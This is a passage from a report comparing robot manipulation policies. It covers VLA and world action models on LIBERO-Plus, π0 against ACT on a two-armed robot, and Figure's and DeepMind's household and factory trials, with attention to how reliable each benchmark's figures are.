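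| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Noise | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, earlier run | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| π0, rerun | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 80.1 | 69.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| GE-Act | 94.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 90.9 | 80.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 92.7 | 82.2 |

The two rows for π0 differ by 16 points overall and by 47 when the camera is changed, which is a reason for caution about the whole table. The rerun used the JAX version of the software, and Zhang and colleagues note a known performance gap between that and the PyTorch version. The three best models are less than six points apart, a smaller difference than the overall one between the two π0 rows.

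The best VLA model led on LIBERO-Plus. On a benchmark for two-armed robots with the same seven kinds of change, the world action model LingBot-VA led with 74.2%, against 58.6% for the VLA model π0.5. But LingBot-VA also led without any change, at 92.1% against 78.4%, so the two kept fairly similar shares of their normal performance (81% and 75%). π0.5 did better when the camera was moved. LingBot-VA's lead also disappears on LIBERO-Plus, where *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists it at 69.5%.

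A clearer advantage of world action models is that some need less robot data. Cosmos-Policy went straight from video pre-training to fine-tuning on the task demonstrations, while π0.5 first trained on recordings from many robots. But world action models were slower in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce a batch of actions and the fastest world action model took 300. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds with the settings that produced its 74.2% result, which is far too slow to catch a slipping cup.

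Later results disagree about which kind generalises better. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) has the cleanest comparison because it adds future prediction to one baseline in four ways. All four improved overall success on LIBERO-Plus, but versions that coupled prediction closely to the language network lost up to 2.9% when the wording changed. *OpenWAM* (2026) compares whole models and finds that world action models fit the training conditions better, while VLA models do better outside them. It adds that large and varied pre-training can make up for either weakness.

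Pre-training may explain most of the disagreement. In *Robust-WAM* (2026), a world action model without large-scale video pre-training fell from 90.6% on LIBERO to 45.5% on LIBERO-Plus, while one with it fell from 97.3% to 80.9%. The two models also differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that predicting images helps mainly when the model was pre-trained on a lot of video.

By late 2026, scores on LIBERO-Plus were high. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with a new starting pose, and *ResWAM* (2026) reports 98.3% with new backgrounds. Both used only the standard LIBERO demonstrations for fine-tuning. ΔWAM's 2.1-point lead over π0.5 is larger than chance would explain in 10,030 trials, but it is small compared with the 16-point difference between two runs of π0.

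*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that, in tests on physical robots, its model DreamZero generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLA models. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their comparison, partly because retraining its 14 billion parameters for the benchmarks would have cost too much.

### A large and a small policy on the same robot

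*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compares π0 with ACT, a small network that learns one task from scratch and takes no instruction. π0 was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations used to train ACT. Most benchmarks lack this comparison with a policy trained on target data alone.

Both policies controlled a physical two-armed ALOHA robot that had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. Each of the first three tasks had 100 demonstrations, and folding the shorts had 200. The policies took turns from identical starting arrangements.

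| Test condition | π0, dish | ACT, dish | π0, all four tasks | ACT, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and positions | 87% | 86% | 72.3% | 48.3% |
| Familiar objects, random positions | 85% | 36% | 66.8% | 17.8% |
| New objects, random positions | 81% | 12% | 58.5% | 5.5% |

On the dish task, the two policies performed equally well until something moved. A team that tested only under familiar conditions would have chosen ACT because it trains in a few hours instead of a day or more. As in the Toyota trials, pre-training helped most when test conditions differed from training conditions.

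The exact figures are doubtful because the stated 50 trials per condition can only produce even percentages, and 87% is odd. However, rounding could not explain the gap between 81% and 12%.

OpenVLA-OFT was pre-trained on nearly a million demonstrations but averaged just 13% even under familiar conditions. Its gripper usually got close to the object and then missed by less than a centimetre. In the same test, a physical robot ignored an instruction to put the sponge in the pot and began its dish-wiping routine instead.

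### Thirty homes and a car factory

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in homes. The company's chief executive said that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the robot worked in them without any new training (Adcock, 2026). It tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels.

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the company's write-up, a living room counted as tidy only if all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket. A bed counted as made only if its pillows and the corners of its cover lay flat in the top third. The robot got no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

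Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version with the same design and task data but no pre-training. The pre-training used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. If each version attempted each chore once in every home, making 90 attempts per version, the Wilson intervals would be roughly 45–65% and 5–17%, so the difference would be too large to attribute to chance even with that few attempts.

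"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and the objects were new to the robot. It had trained on all three chores in other places, with different toys, towels and bedding. This is still a real step beyond the previous model, Helix 02, which used data from the place where it was going to work, as the Korean forum post *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains. The new model also needed only half as much task data, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). However, the robot was slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

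Google DeepMind reported a much higher success rate when it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But a production line repeats the same job with the same kinds of parts, so it varies far less than 30 homes do.

The success rate of the model's predecessor varied widely between tasks. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, on humanoid.guide, reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of trials, but screwed in a bulb in only 36% and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

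General-purpose language models can also control a robot body to some extent. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes (Wilson interval 51% to 70%). Controlling a humanoid is very different from what these models mostly do, but the test did not involve a physical robot.

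### Why policies fail benchmarks and still fold towels

Model age partly explains the differences in scores. The worst LIBERO-Plus results came from models from 2024 and 2025. With a new starting pose, π0 scored 6.0% in the earlier run, while π0.5 scored 77.5% and ΔWAM scored 96.2%. Model size explains less, since the two-billion-parameter Cosmos-Policy beat the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus by more than 12 points.

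Newer models still have this problem. π0.5's success rate fell to 18% on the hardest level of LIBERO-X. This is probably partly because models memorise movements and forget earlier training when they are fine-tuned on narrow data. Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning harmed the models' pre-trained abilities even though the DROID data is varied. In Figure's own comparison, the version without pre-training failed in 91% of attempts in the same homes as the pre-trained version.

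The tests also differ in what they require, because benchmark designers look for changes that break policies, while companies choose jobs that their robots have a fair chance of doing. Figure, for example, built a separate policy for each chore from one pre-trained model, so the robot never had to use an instruction to decide whether to fold towels or make the bed. A policy that ignored instructions, the fault that Fei and colleagues found, could therefore have passed Figure's test.

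A success rate depends on how much work counts as one success. If a robot puts away each toy with a probability of 96% and its errors are independent, it will clear all 14 toys from a living room in $0.96^{14}$, or 56%, of attempts. The comparison with the factory robot is rough, because Helix 2.5's 56% is an average over three chores and handling car parts differs from handling toys. But if the factory result counts parts one at a time, the two robots may be about equally reliable.
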